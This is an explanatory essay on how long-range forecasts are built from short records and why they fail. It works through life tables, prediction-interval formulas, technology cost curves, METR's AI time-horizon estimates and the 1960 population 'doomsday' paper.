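# Forecasting the distant future from short trends, and how such forecasts fail

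## How a short record becomes a distant forecast

Long-range forecasts often rest on short records. A forecaster measures how fast a quantity is changing over a few years, assumes it will keep changing the same way, and estimates its value decades or even centuries ahead. Demographers do this with death rates, engineers with the cost of new technologies, and AI researchers with the computing power used to train a model and with time horizons, meaning the length of task a model can complete. Two quantities matter in every case. The observation window is the span of time or age over which the forecaster measured the trend. The forecast distance is how far the forecast extends past the last observation.

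The most familiar number of this kind is period life expectancy at birth. *United States Life Tables, 2024* (Arias, Xu and Tejada-Vera, 2026) puts it at 79.0 years for the United States. The calculation applies a single year's death probabilities, those of 2024, to an imaginary group of 100,000 newborns, one age at a time. At 2024 rates, about 0.55% of infants die before their first birthday, so 553 of the group die and 99,447 remain. The rate for one-year-olds then removes another 40, and so on up to age 100, which 2,116 of them reach. Altogether the group lives 7,897,103 years, an average of 79.0 years each.

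The observation window is one year. A child born in 2024 will not turn 99 until 2123, but the table gives that child the death rate of people who were already 99 in 2024. As Our World in Data's *Period versus cohort measures* (2023) points out, the result summarizes one year's death rates and is not a prediction. It becomes one when somebody reads it as the number of years a baby will live. According to the UK's Office for National Statistics (ONS), the period figure would match cohort life expectancy, the average lifespan of people born in the same year, only if death rates at each age never changed.

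They do change, and usually downwards. French babies born in 1930 had a period life expectancy of 57 years and went on to live 69 years on average, as Our World in Data's *On average, people have lived much longer than the period life expectancy* shows. A bad year can distort the figure much more. In the series that Arias and colleagues publish, US life expectancy was 50.9 years in 1917, 39.1 in 1918, when the influenza pandemic struck, and 54.7 in 1919. Taken as a forecast, the 1918 number has that year's babies facing pandemic death rates every year until they die. They faced them once. Cohen, Tillinghast and Canudas-Romo, in *No consistent effects of prenatal or neonatal exposure to Spanish flu*, looked for lasting harm in the late-life death rates of people born around the pandemic in 24 countries, and calculated a loss of at most 20 days of life expectancy. (Researchers disagree about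 this: a chart for England and Wales that Our World in Data reproduces has people born during the pandemic at higher risk throughout their lives.)

Every forecast of this type involves measuring a rate over a window, choosing a curve for the quantity to follow, and assuming that the curve holds to the target date. The choice of curve is easy to miss in period life expectancy because the curve is a flat line, which assumes that the death rate at each age won't change. That assumption was out of date almost immediately in the US. Tsai (2026) reports in *Provisional Data* that the US death rate fell 4.6% in 2025, with declines in every age group.

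For the UK's official projections, *Past and projected period and cohort life tables* (2026), ONS statisticians took deaths and populations from 1975 to 2024 and fitted a model of how death rates vary with age, calendar year and year of birth. They assumed that the rate of improvement at each age would move gradually to a long-term value, reach it in the 25th year and then stay there. That value, chosen partly from past trends and partly from expert opinion, is a fall in death rates of 1.1% a year up to age 90, tapering to nothing at 110. On these assumptions, a girl born in the UK in 2024 will live 90.2 years on average, compared with a period life expectancy of 83.3.

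With a long-term rate of 0.5% a year she gets 87.1 years, and with 1.9% she gets 94.0, a spread of almost seven years from the same half-century of data. The range has no stated probability. The statisticians raised the upper rate from 1.5% in their previous round, partly to illustrate the result's sensitivity over a wider range. The ONS acknowledges that its assumptions will "inevitably be proved wrong to a greater or lesser extent".

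### Rates, survival and straight lines

A hazard rate is the rate at which those still surviving die or fail, per unit of time. For people, the Human Mortality Database, a public collection of death records from countries with good registration, calculates it by dividing the number of deaths by the time people spent exposed to the risk. In the 2024 US table, 2,723 of the table's imaginary group die between their 80th and 81st birthdays, and the group lives 57,635 person-years in that interval. Dividing the first number by the second gives a hazard rate of about 0.047 per year. Only survivors count in the denominator. Fewer people die between 95 and 96 (2,276) because few are left, but the hazard rate there is 0.254, more than five times as high.

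The survival curve gives the share of the original group still alive at each age. In the same table 98,950 of the 100,000 are alive at 20 and 43,776 at 85, so a 20-year-old would have a 44.2% chance of reaching 85 if the rates of 2024 lasted. Hazard and survival hold the same information in different forms. If h(u) is the hazard rate at age u, the share surviving to age x is

S(x) = exp(−∫₀ˣ h(u) du),

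which means that survival depends on all the hazard accumulated up to that age. Anyone who forecasts the hazard rate has therefore forecast lifespans as well.

Doubling time is how long a quantity takes to double at its current growth rate. A quantity that starts at 100 and grows 10% a year passes 200 after a little more than seven years and 400 after about seven more. Hazard rates, such as death rates, can also have doubling times. Gompertz's law is the finding that adult death rates rise exponentially with age, and *Deciphering death* (Kirkwood, 2015) gives a doubling time of about eight years of age for humans after mid-life.

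On a logarithmic scale, equal distances stand for equal ratios. The step from 1 to 10 is as long as the step from 10 to 100, and the step from 3 to 6 is as long as the one from 50 to 100. Forecasters like this scale because it turns steady proportional growth into a straight line, and the reason takes only a little algebra. Suppose a quantity y starts at a and grows in proportion to its own size at a constant rate b. Then

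y = a·eᵇᵗ, and so ln y = ln a + bt.

The second equation is a straight line in t with slope b. Conversely, a straight line means a constant growth rate, because the slope of ln y at any moment is (1/y)(dy/dt), the proportional growth rate. In the 10% example, the base-10 logarithms of 100, 110, 121 and 133.1 are 2.000, 2.041, 2.083 and 2.124, which rise by about 0.041 each time. The doubling time is ln 2 / b, so a steeper line means a shorter doubling time, and a line that bends upwards means the doubling time is shrinking.

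A straight line is very easy to extend with a ruler, which is a large part of its appeal and also of its danger.

### Four ways to be wrong

The forecaster may have estimated the rate badly. US life expectancy rose from 47.3 years in 1900 to 51.5 in 1902, a gain of 2.1 years per calendar year. Ten more years at that pace would have brought it to 72.5 by 1912, but the actual figure was 53.5. The forecast could miss by this much without any dramatic change in the world, because two years is too short a period to separate a trend from ordinary variation from year to year. By 1904 the figure had fallen to 47.6. A straight line from 1902 at the average pace of 1900 to 2024, roughly a quarter of a year per calendar year, would have come within a year of the actual 1912 figure, though nobody in 1902 knew that pace.

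Statistics handles this failure better than the others. The scatter of the observations around the fitted line gives some idea of how uncertain the slope is, and a longer record or a larger sample reduces that uncertainty. Refitting the line to slightly different periods is a crude check, but it would have been enough here.

More data of the same kind won't help if the curve has the wrong shape. Take the 2024 US death probabilities for ages 60 to 70 and pretend that nothing is known about older people. The probability of dying within a year rises from 0.88% to 1.81%, a doubling time of about 9.6 years, and on a logarithmic plot the points look beautifully straight: none is more than 2% away from the line that joins the two ends. Extend that line to age 85 and it gives 5.4%. The table has 7.8%, nearly half as high again. Chance isn't a plausible culprit, because more than three million deaths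 lie behind the table. The line bends. Between 70 and 80 the doubling time is about 7.4 years, and in the early eighties it is shorter still. (Some of the bend may come from comparing different generations, since the 85-year-olds of 2024 were born a quarter of a century before the 60-year-olds. A forecaster who saw only the ten-year window would have no way to tell.)

Benjamin Gompertz, the actuary behind the law, understood the problem two centuries ago. Kirkwood quotes the opening of Gompertz's 1825 paper, where Gompertz recalls an earlier observation that the number of people still living follows a geometric series closely over a short enough period, "whatever the law may be". Constant proportional change produces a geometric series. Almost any smooth curve looks like one over a narrow enough window, so a good fit over a short window is weak evidence for the curve. Gompertz's new claim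 was about long periods, so it needed long tables to support it. Evidence about a curve's shape comes from records that run far enough to include its later part, laboratory populations that researchers can watch until the last animal dies, and theory about what drives the growth and what might stop it.

Even a forecast that uses a well-measured rate and the right curve fails if the process changes. The economist David Hendry gives an example in an interview, Ericsson's *Economic Forecasting in Theory and Practice* (2016). In late 1967 Hendry used a small model of the British economy to forecast consumer spending for the next two quarters. Early in 1968 the finance minister threatened to raise a sales tax unless people spent less. People spent more, especially on durable goods. The minister then raised the tax, and spending fell. The model had no term for the threat, the tax rise or the response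 to either, and its forecasts missed by a huge margin.

Hendry (2000) sorts the sources of error in economic forecasts in *A General Forecast-error Taxonomy*. He finds that shifts in the underlying process are a major cause of systematic failure, while other sources seem to pose fewer problems. The Economics Observatory likewise traces forecast failure to "location shifts", in which the average value of the data changes unexpectedly after the forecast.

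It is far from clear that this ranking holds for long-range trends. Leaving out a variable whose influence averages to zero makes forecasts noisier without biasing them, whereas the wrong growth curve introduces a bias that grows each year. The curve's shape therefore probably matters more over decades than over the next few quarters.

Data from inside the observation window can't reveal a change that comes after it. Knowledge of the mechanism helps, and so does comparing old forecasts with what followed, which at least shows how often processes of a given kind change. A backtest creates this comparison artificially. The forecaster uses only the data available at some past date and checks the result against later observations, which have to stay out of the fit. As an undergraduate in the 1960s, Hendry "forecast" the last observation in a series with a model fitted to the whole series, including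 that observation, and got reasonably close, a result Hendry now calls unsurprising.

Finally, the definition of the measured quantity may change, as it does for deaths by cause. Doctors and statisticians classify deaths under an international scheme, which is revised periodically to account for newly identified diseases and better diagnosis. The additions include HIV/AIDS and Alzheimer's, according to the Human Mortality Database. A series for one cause can therefore jump in the year of a revision even if nobody's health has changed. The direct remedy is to code one sample of deaths under both the old scheme and the new. The Human Mortality Database has usable results of this kind for only two countries in its cause-of-death collection, England and Wales and the United States, and only for the most recent change of scheme. For other countries and earlier changes, researchers have to reconstruct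 the links between old and new categories afterwards, and then look for remaining breaks in the series.

It is often hard to tell which failure has occurred. Healthcare Management's *ONS lowers life expectancy projections* reports that the official projection of life expectancy for British babies born in 2023 is about five and a half years lower than the one made in 2010. The earlier statisticians may have overestimated the pace of improvement, or the pace may have changed afterward, and the size of the revision doesn't show which. Both figures are still projections, so the older one may turn out to be more accurate.

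### Why death rates make a good test

Total death rates avoid most of these difficulties of interpretation. Reclassifying causes of death doesn't affect them, and the Human Mortality Database calculates them by the same method for every population and period. But the early US figures above cover only the states that registered deaths (ten plus the District of Columbia in 1900, and 34 states by 1920), so some of the movement in that series may come from changes in which states were included.

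The records are also long. Sweden's begins in 1751, the first year with detailed data, according to the Human Mortality Database's *About Mortality Data for Sweden*. The database covers 41 countries or areas, according to the MPIDR, the German demographic research institute that co-sponsors it. Few data series in technology, and none in AI, are nearly as long as Sweden's.

Forecasts of how long a birth cohort will live can eventually be checked. The Human Mortality Database's *Complete Data Series* includes cohort life tables for populations in which at least one birth cohort has been observed from birth until its last members died. For those cohorts, anyone can use the death rates of the birth year to make a forecast by any method and compare it with how long people actually lived.

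The data are weakest at the highest ages. People, or the relatives and officials who report on them, sometimes exaggerate age, and a few false centenarians can badly distort the data where there are few real ones. The Human Mortality Database estimates the size of the oldest groups from later death records instead of censuses, which reduces the problem but, by its own account, removes only some of the bias. The remaining bias is a problem because demographers disagree about whether death rates at these ages keep climbing or level off.

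## Theory: how fast the error grows with forecast distance

Suppose a quantity grows exponentially, and its growth rate and definition stay the same until the target date. A forecaster who correctly assumes all this can still be badly wrong, because they have to estimate the rate from a few noisy measurements. Statisticians can calculate the likely size of this error, and they usually express it as a prediction interval, the range within which a future observation should fall with a stated probability if the model is right.

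### A straight line on a logarithmic scale

The simplest method is to fit a straight line to the logarithms of the measurements and extend it. The standard formula, which Penn State's *Prediction Interval for a New Response* explains, gives the variance of the forecast error (its average squared size) as

s² × [1 + 1/n + (x − x̄)²/S].

Here n is the number of measurements, s is their typical scatter around the line, x is the date of the forecast and x̄ is the average date of the measurements. S is the sum of (xᵢ − x̄)² over all the measurements, so it is larger when their dates are more spread out.

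The 1 represents the scatter of the future observation around the true line, which no amount of past data removes. The 1/n comes from uncertainty about the line's height and shrinks as measurements accumulate. The remaining term comes from uncertainty about the slope. An error in the slope tilts the line around the middle of the data, so the resulting forecast error grows in proportion to the distance from the middle, and its variance grows with the square of that distance.

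Now take a quantity that someone measures six times over one year, at 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1.0 years. With logarithms to base 2, one unit is one doubling. Let the points scatter around the line by half a doubling, a factor of about 1.4. Their average date is 0.5 and S is 0.70. For a 95% interval the forecaster takes the square root of the variance and multiplies it by a number from Student's t distribution, which for six points is 2.776. One year after the last measurement, x is 2:

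1 + 1/6 + 1.5²/0.70 = 4.38

2.776 × 0.5 × √4.38 = 2.9 doublings

2^2.9 ≈ 7.5

Five years after the last measurement, x is 6:

1 + 1/6 + 5.5²/0.70 = 44.4

2.776 × 0.5 × √44.4 = 9.25 doublings

2^9.25 ≈ 600

So the interval is a factor of 7.5 each way after one year and about 600 each way after five. If the fitted doubling time is six months, the central forecast for five years out is growth of about 1,000-fold, with an interval from less than one doubling to more than 600,000-fold. That range is too wide to be much use, even under the generous assumption that the curve was exactly right and stayed right.

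Uncertainty in the slope accounts for 73% of the forecast variance at one year and 97% at five. The same six points put the growth rate anywhere between 0.3 and 3.7 doublings a year, so the doubling time could be anywhere from three months to three years. The interval is also wider because six points give only a rough estimate of their own scatter. The multiplier of 2.776 allows for the possibility that they happened to fall unusually close to the line. If the forecaster knew the true scatter, the multiplier would be 1.96, and the factor at five years would fall from about 600 to about 90.

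Lengthening the observation window helps more than adding measurements within it, because S grows with the square of the window's length but only in proportion to the number of measurements. If the scatter stays the same, spreading the six measurements over two years instead of one cuts the five-year factor from 600 to about 37. Taking twelve measurements within the single year cuts it to about 54. Halving the error in the slope requires either a window twice as long or about four times as many measurements.

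Chatfield (1998) points out in *Prediction Intervals* that an interval calculated on a logarithmic scale keeps its probability when its two ends are converted back to ordinary units. The central forecast converts to a median, which can differ greatly from the average when the uncertainty is this lopsided. The formula's conditions are harder to meet. Penn State requires independent, normally distributed errors with constant variance, and a value of x within the scope of the data. Extrapolation breaks the last condition by definition. This does no harm in the example only because the example assumes that the line continues.

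### When shocks accumulate

In the straight-line model, an unusually good or bad year has no effect on the next one, and the quantity immediately returns to its line. This assumption is implausible for many series. If a new manufacturing process cuts the cost of a product by a third, next year's cost will start from the lower level.

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, therefore treat the logarithm of a technology's cost as a random walk with drift. Each year it changes by a constant amount μ, the drift, plus a random shock e:

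yₜ = yₜ₋₁ + μ + eₜ.

Each shock has a permanent effect on the level of the series. The forecaster estimates the drift as the average of the last m yearly changes. When these changes are added up, the intermediate values cancel, so the estimate is just the last value minus the first, divided by m. It therefore depends on only two observations, and one unusual year at either end is enough to distort it.

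The size of the error follows in a few steps. After τ more years, the actual value is today's value, plus τ times the true drift, plus τ new shocks. The forecast is today's value plus τ times the estimated drift. Subtracting one from the other leaves

error = τ × (true drift − estimated drift) + the sum of τ future shocks.

If the shocks are independent and each has variance K², the sum of τ of them has variance τK². The estimated drift is off by the average of m past shocks, which has variance K²/m, and multiplying an error by τ multiplies its variance by τ². Past and future shocks are independent of each other, so the two variances add:

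error variance = K² × (τ + τ²/m).

The τ term comes from future shocks, which would cause error even if the forecaster knew the drift perfectly, and the τ²/m term comes from error in estimating the drift.

With five past changes, a forecast one year ahead has variance 1 + 1/5 = 1.2 in units of K², so the typical error is about 1.1 times a single year's shock. Twenty years ahead, the variance is 20 + 400/5 = 100, and the typical error is ten times a single year's shock. Error in the estimated drift accounts for 17% of the variance at one year and 80% at twenty, and future shocks account for the rest. The two contributions are equal when τ equals m, so when a forecast extends further ahead than the period used to estimate the drift, most of the variance comes from error in that estimate.

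Farmer and Lafond, who tested their formula against the cost records of 53 technologies, found that the logarithm of the cost of solar modules fell by about 0.10 a year, with yearly shocks of about 0.15. At that rate, the cost would fall to 14% of its starting value in twenty years. A 95% forecast interval based on only five yearly changes would run from 0.2% of the starting cost to almost nine times the starting cost. With the 33 changes that Farmer and Lafond had, it would run from 2% to 76%, if the shocks are independent.

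According to R-bloggers' *Prediction intervals too narrow*, one of the two functions that can fit this model in a widely available forecasting package for the programming language R leaves out the uncertainty in the drift. With five past changes and a forecast distance of twenty years, that would make the interval less than half as wide as it should be (√20, or about 4.5, instead of 10).

A short record rarely shows whether a series is a random walk or a line with scatter around it. Farmer and Lafond found most of their series much too short for the usual tests. A forecaster who mistakes a random walk for a line may extend a trend that arose purely by chance. Nelson and Kang (1983), in *Pitfalls in the Use of Time as an Explanatory Variable in Regression*, fitted straight lines to random walks with no drift. The lines "explained" about 44% of the variation on average, however long the series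 was, and conventional tests were strongly biased towards finding a trend.

### Why stated intervals are too narrow

Chatfield reports that, in practice, more than 5% of future observations usually fall outside 95% prediction intervals. One reason is that the underlying process changes. Other reasons apply even when the process stays the same, and involve how the forecaster collected and chose the data.

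Both formulas assume independent errors, and their results can depend heavily on this assumption. Copying each of the six measurements in the straight-line example would give twelve points but no new information. Yet the formula would then have n = 12, a doubled S and a smaller multiplier, and the factor at five years would drop from about 600 to 27.

Real data contain near-copies instead of exact ones. METR, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, estimates AI time horizons from how often models complete a set of software tasks. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) explain in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that the 228 tasks belong to only 79 families, and that tasks within a family behave alike. A model that solves one task probably solves the others in its family, so the tasks provide less evidence than 228 independent tests would. METR gives large families less weight for this reason.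 Nguyen and Fithian call the assumption that all the results are independent "certainly wrong", but add that this doesn't necessarily make the fitted success curves wrong. Correlated errors often distort the interval more than the central estimate.

Errors can also be correlated over time, so that one year of unusually fast progress tends to be followed by another. Farmer and Lafond found that ignoring this correlation made the predicted squared errors for technology costs too small by about a factor of two. In the solar example, using the degree of correlation that best matched their data widens the twenty-year interval from 2–76% of the starting cost to roughly 1–140%, so the forecaster can no longer rule out a rise in price.

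Choosing the window after looking at the data can be just as misleading. Climate researchers disagreed over a case of this kind. In one dataset, global temperatures rose by 0.017°C a year from 1972 to 2000 but only 0.003°C a year from 2001 to 2014, and some researchers concluded that warming had slowed significantly. Rahmstorf, Foster and Cahill (2017), in *Global temperature evolution*, agree that if warming had continued steadily, a 14-year period picked at random would have less than a 2% chance of showing a trend that low. But people noticed this period because its trend was low, so it was not a random pick.

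The three researchers simulated 10,000 temperature records, each 43 years long, with the old warming trend and the old amount of year-to-year noise. In 31% of them, a 14-year stretch at least as flat as the real one appeared somewhere in the record. In a second dataset, counting such stretches wherever they fell raised the chance from under 10% to 73%. The 31% and 73% figures are probably still too low, because the researchers kept the length fixed at 14 years, which people had also chosen after seeing the data.

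A forecaster who fits a line to the latest burst of growth runs the same risk in the other direction. Still, recent data can be the better choice, because old data are a poor guide if the process has changed. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) used six years of data to put the doubling time of time horizons at around seven months, and also reported a fit to 2024 and 2025 alone. The shorter window brought forward the date at which AI would complete month-long tasks by about two and a half years. The full paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), gave an 80% interval for that date of mid-2028 to mid-2030, centred on mid-2029, so the change of window moved the central estimate outside the interval. METR's researchers had little confidence in the short window, which contained only seven frontier models, but thought there were reasons to expect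 recent trends to be more informative. They showed both results, which is more honest than choosing one. Neither fit's interval includes the uncertainty about which window is right.

Trying several models and keeping the best one has a similar effect. Chatfield notes that the theory behind the straight-line formula doesn't apply when a forecaster uses the same data to choose a model and to fit it, because the chosen model will look better than it is. He also describes a comparison of ten economic models that used data up to 1980 to predict the 1990 oil price. None of their prediction intervals contained the actual price.

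Plotting only record-setters is another way to get a clean line from messy data. Imagine 100 AI models of equal average ability, whose measured scores differ only by chance. The first is automatically a record, the second has a one-in-two chance of setting a new one, the tenth has a one-in-ten chance, and so on. These chances add up to about five records, so a chart of records alone would show about five points, each higher than the last. If the scores have a standard deviation of half a doubling, the final record would be about 2.4 times the average, even though the models had not improved.

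When there is real progress, the distortion is usually smaller. The records run above the average by a fairly steady margin, so the slope may be about right. But the scatter understates how much models vary, because the chart leaves out every result that didn't set a record. The errors also aren't independent, because a lucky measurement remains the record until something beats it. The slope can also be too steep if developers release more models each year, because more attempts produce higher records.

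A run of records isn't evidence of acceleration either. In most datasets, 2014, 2015 and 2016 each set a new record for global temperature, which had never happened three years in a row. Rahmstorf and colleagues found the whole series consistent with the same steady trend since the 1970s plus random variation. For AI, a further problem is that a chart of the best measured models may omit some of the best models. METR cautions in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that its results shouldn't be treated as a complete record of the most capable models, because it has limited capacity and skips some releases.

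### Errors in level and errors in rate

Forecasters often want to know when a quantity will reach some threshold, rather than what its value will be on a given date. The wait is the number of doublings still needed multiplied by the doubling time. An error in the current level affects this estimate very differently from an error in the growth rate.

Suppose an AI model has a time horizon of one hour and the threshold is a working month, or 167 hours. Reaching the threshold takes 7.4 doublings, or 52 months at seven months each. If the measurements are too high and the true time horizon is only six minutes, it takes another 3.3 doublings, or 23 months. The delay would be the same 23 months for a threshold a thousand times higher. But if the doubling time is 20% longer than estimated, the whole wait is 20% longer, so the delay grows with the distance to the threshold.

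| | Wait for 167 hours | Wait for 167,000 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Level and rate both correct | 52 months | 121 months |
| True level one-tenth of the measured level | 75 months | 145 months |
| True doubling time 20% longer | 62 months | 146 months |

So at the nearer threshold, a tenfold error in the level causes a larger forecast error than a 20% error in the rate, and at the further one the two cause about the same error. Beyond that, the rate matters more. Death rates work the same way. If they double every eight years of age, a population with half the usual death rate at every age reaches any given level of risk eight years later than usual, whether that level is typical of 60-year-olds or of 90-year-olds. If that population's death rate took longer to double, the gap would widen with age.

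METR defends its forecasts by noting that measurements wrong by a factor of ten would change arrival dates by only about two years. This is correct, and reassuring about measurement error. METR was less certain about the rate, which it put at roughly one to four doublings a year. The 7.4 doublings in the example would take more than seven years at the slowest of these rates and less than two at the fastest.

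The reassurance also depends on the measurements being wrong by the same factor throughout. If they are too low for weak models and about right for strong ones, the line through them will be too steep and the estimated growth rate too high. This probably happened when METR's researchers applied their method to SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems whose time estimates came from annotators, not from timed attempts. The doubling time was around 70 days, compared with 143 days for 2024 models on METR's own tasks. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* offers a likely explanation for at least part of the gap. The annotators had underestimated how long people take, especially on the easiest problems, which made the weaker models look worse than they were and progress look faster.

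## Theory: why early data cannot show whether growth will level off or run away

A prediction interval is only valid if the forecaster has chosen the right curve, and early data are a poor guide to that choice. Three curves look almost the same at first. One keeps growing at a constant proportional rate, another levels off, and the last reaches infinity on a finite date. Each assumes something different about how growth depends on the size y that the quantity has already reached:

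Exponential: dy/dt = ry, so y = y₀·eʳᵗ

Logistic: dy/dt = ry(1 − y/K), so y = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − m)))

Hyperbolic: dy/dt = ay², so y = 1 / (a(T − t))

In the logistic curve, K is the ceiling and m is the date when y reaches half of K. While y is small compared with K, the factor 1 − y/K is close to 1, so growth is nearly exponential. As y approaches K, the factor approaches 0 and growth levels off.

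In the hyperbolic curve, the proportional growth rate is ay, so the rate doubles whenever y doubles. y is inversely proportional to the time left before T, so it doubles each time the remaining time halves. With 40 years left, the next doubling takes 20 years, the one after that 10, then 5, then 2.5, and infinitely many doublings fit into the 40 years. No real quantity can follow this curve all the way to T, although one may follow it for a long time.

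### How noise hides the difference

Early on, the logistic curve is close to the exponential K·e^(r(t − m)). The logistic divided by the exponential is 1 / (1 + e^(r(t − m))), which equals 1 − y/K. A quantity at 5% of its ceiling is thus 5% below the exponential, and one at 20% is 20% below.

Even this overstates the forecaster's chances, because nobody knows the matching exponential in advance. The forecaster has to fit an exponential to the data, and fitting removes most of the gap between it and the logistic. While the quantity grows from 2.5% to 5% of its ceiling, an exponential through both endpoints never differs from the logistic by more than about 0.2%, and few real measurements are that precise. Yet the quantity will reach half its ceiling after only 4.2 more of its original doubling times, and by then the matching exponential will be twice the actual value.

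A made-up series with a little noise has the values 98, 116, 137, 151, 164 and 207 in years 0 to 5. The table compares three curves, each fitted by least squares to the logarithms of these values. The logistic curve has its ceiling set at 400.

| Curve | Typical miss, years 0–5 | Year 6 | Year 7 | Year 9 | Year 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 3.6% | 218 | 239 | 278 | 395 |
| Exponential | 3.3% | 230 | 265 | 350 | about 3,200 |
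| Hyperbolic | 3.9% | 257 | 342 | about 1,000 | none: infinite in year 10 |

The exponential fits best, but if the errors are normally distributed, the six points are less than three times as likely under the best exponential as under the best hyperbola. Someone with a decent theoretical reason to expect a hyperbola could reasonably still favor one.

Another measurement or two would help to rule out this particular hyperbola or a ceiling as low as 400. Higher ceilings stay hidden for longer. A logistic with a ceiling of 4,000 fits the six points as well as the exponential does and stays within 3% of it until year 10, but its forecast for year 25 is about 1,900. (Forecasters have fitted both levelling and faster-than-exponential curves to AI data, with the same difficulty.)

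### The turning point of an epidemic

A visible slowdown does not prove that growth will level off. Castro, Ares and colleagues (2020) showed why in *Predictability*, using the first wave of COVID-19 in Spain.

Their model adds a lockdown to a standard model of infection. Uninfected people enter confinement at a rate q and leave it at a rate p. Before the lockdown, cases grow at a rate β − ρ, where β is the rate of infection and ρ is the rate at which infected people recover or die. As people move into confinement, the growth rate drifts towards

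βp/(p + q) − ρ.

If this is negative, cases peak and then fall. If it is positive, cases go back to growing exponentially at a slower pace, until the virus starts to run out of people to infect. The curve bends downwards in both cases, so forecasters can't tell from the bend alone whether a peak is coming.

The typical values in the Spanish fit were β = 0.425, ρ = 0.021, q = 0.062 and p = 0.007 per day. With these values, cases double every 1.7 days at first and eventually every 31 days. That slowdown would look like success on a chart, but cases keep growing and never peak. If p were 0.003 instead of 0.007, so that slightly fewer people left confinement each day, cases would peak and then decline.

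Castro and colleagues fitted the model to case counts up to 29 March 2020. It matched the past well and gave a 26% chance that the lockdown would produce a peak. The 95% interval ranged from a flattening curve to continued exponential growth. Cases peaked around 18 April, but this doesn't prove the forecast wrong, because the 26% applied to the measures in place before the government tightened the lockdown on 30 March.

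Better data would not have fixed this. Castro and colleagues also generated artificial case counts from the model itself, with no noise or gaps, and fitted the model to the growth phase. The possible paths still varied widely, because the fitting method allowed for small errors, and small differences in the parameters grew into large differences in cases. Adding more days of data did not always narrow the range.

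All this comes from one simple model, and the problem is worst near the threshold between success and failure. But the criticism of logistic forecasts applies more widely. A logistic curve has a ceiling built in, so it can't represent growth that slows down without stopping. If it is fitted to a temporary slowdown, it will show a ceiling even if none exists.

### Stacked S-curves

Growth can also level off repeatedly and still look exponential over the long run. Suppose each technology in a series follows a logistic curve, and every five years a new one arrives with a ceiling ten times as high as the last. Over a few years, performance rises in S-shaped steps. Over decades, it grows an average of tenfold every five years, or about 58% a year, and the steps look like wobbles around a straight line on a logarithmic scale.

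When someone predicts that a trend will end because the current technology is near its limits, a common reply is that a new technology will take over and continue the trend. A limit on one technology needn't be a limit on the whole series. But for growth to stay exponential, breakthroughs have to keep arriving at the same pace and keep multiplying performance by the same factor, and that is also an assumption. If each breakthrough instead raises the ceiling by a fixed amount, long-run growth is linear. If breakthroughs multiply performance by the same factor but come at ever shorter intervals, growth is faster than exponential.

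Suppose the breakthroughs arrive randomly and independently, one every five years on average. A twenty-year forecast then relies on four of them. The standard deviation of the number that arrive is the square root of the average, which here is two. Each breakthrough is worth a factor of ten, so a typical error in the forecast is a factor of 100 in either direction. The error would be much smaller if the same growth came from many small breakthroughs.

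The data therefore have to span many breakthroughs, because measurements taken within a single step, however frequent, don't show how often new steps arrive. Even a long record can't guarantee another breakthrough. Until the current technology levels off, the data look the same whether or not a successor is on its way.

### The population doomsday of 2026

In November 1960, Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot of the University of Illinois published a paper in *Science* called "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026". They collected 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958, and found that growth had sped up as the population grew.

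They had a theory to go with it. The usual argument for a logistic curve is that crowding increases competition and slows growth. The three researchers replied that people, unlike fruit flies in a milk bottle, communicate and cooperate, so a larger population may be better at overcoming natural hazards. They therefore let the proportional growth rate rise with the population N, as a₀N^(1/k). The solution is a general form of the hyperbola:

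N = C / (T − t)ᵏ.

The best fit had k = 0.990 ± 0.009, very close to the simple hyperbola with k = 1, and C = 1.79 × 10¹¹. The date of infinite population, T, was 2026.87 ± 5.50 years. The central estimate falls in mid-November 2026, and von Foerster picked Friday the 13th, his birthday. "It was a joke," the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen told Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*.

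*Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026* (Shendruk, 2026) explains that, under the formula, the doubling time would shrink to five years in 2016 and to six months in late 2025. The population would pass 25 billion by 2020. Demographers objected that the doubling time could hardly fall below the nine months of pregnancy, according to Slashdot's *A 1960 Paper Published In Science Predicts World Will End Next Month* (2026), which reproduces part of a report from *Science*. The public health expert Harold Dorn predicted that the forecast would set a record "for the short length of time required to demonstrate its unreliability".

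In 1987 the systems scientist Umpleby published a piece in *Science* entitled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, by Willms, finds that the population was still ahead of the formula in 1994, roughly halfway to doomsday. The historian Alan MacEachern, whom Gibbs also interviewed, says the formula began to decline around 1993.

After that the two parted quickly. The world had about 3 billion people in 1960 and has around 8.3 billion now, according to DeGeurin (2026), in *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026*. Simple exponential growth would have been a far better forecast. The formula's own growth rate for 1960 was 1.5% a year, and 3 billion people growing at that rate for 66 years become about 8 billion. (This is partly luck, since faster growth in the early decades made up for slower growth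 later.)

The growth rate fell below the formula's prediction well before the population did, so anyone who checked only the total would have noticed the failure late. Actual growth peaked in the 1960s at just over 2% a year and has since fallen below 1%. The formula's rate, 0.99/(T − t), kept rising, to 2.1% in 1980, 2.9% in 1993 and 9% in 2016. Actual growth was already below the formula's rate by about 1980, but the rapid growth of the 1960s had put the population above the predicted total, which took more than a decade to catch up.

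The immediate cause was that people had fewer children. Joel Cohen criticizes von Foerster for not allowing for the possibility that they would choose to. According to Shendruk, the global birth rate is now roughly half what it was in 1960. IFLScience's *Has The World Already Dropped Below Replacement Fertility Rate?* (2026) describes an analysis finding that world fertility is probably already too low to replace each generation.

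The 1960 paper proposed roughly this remedy. It concluded that halting population growth would mean cutting the birth rate to about half, and called for some means of control, a "peoplo-stat". Rocha, who discussed the paper with von Foerster, says in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster’s “doomsday” equation* (2026) that it was a tongue-in-cheek argument for doing something about population growth. The paper's subtitle was also conditional, since it said the population would approach infinity if it grew as it had for two millennia. As with period life expectancy, the calculation became a prediction only when people left out the condition.

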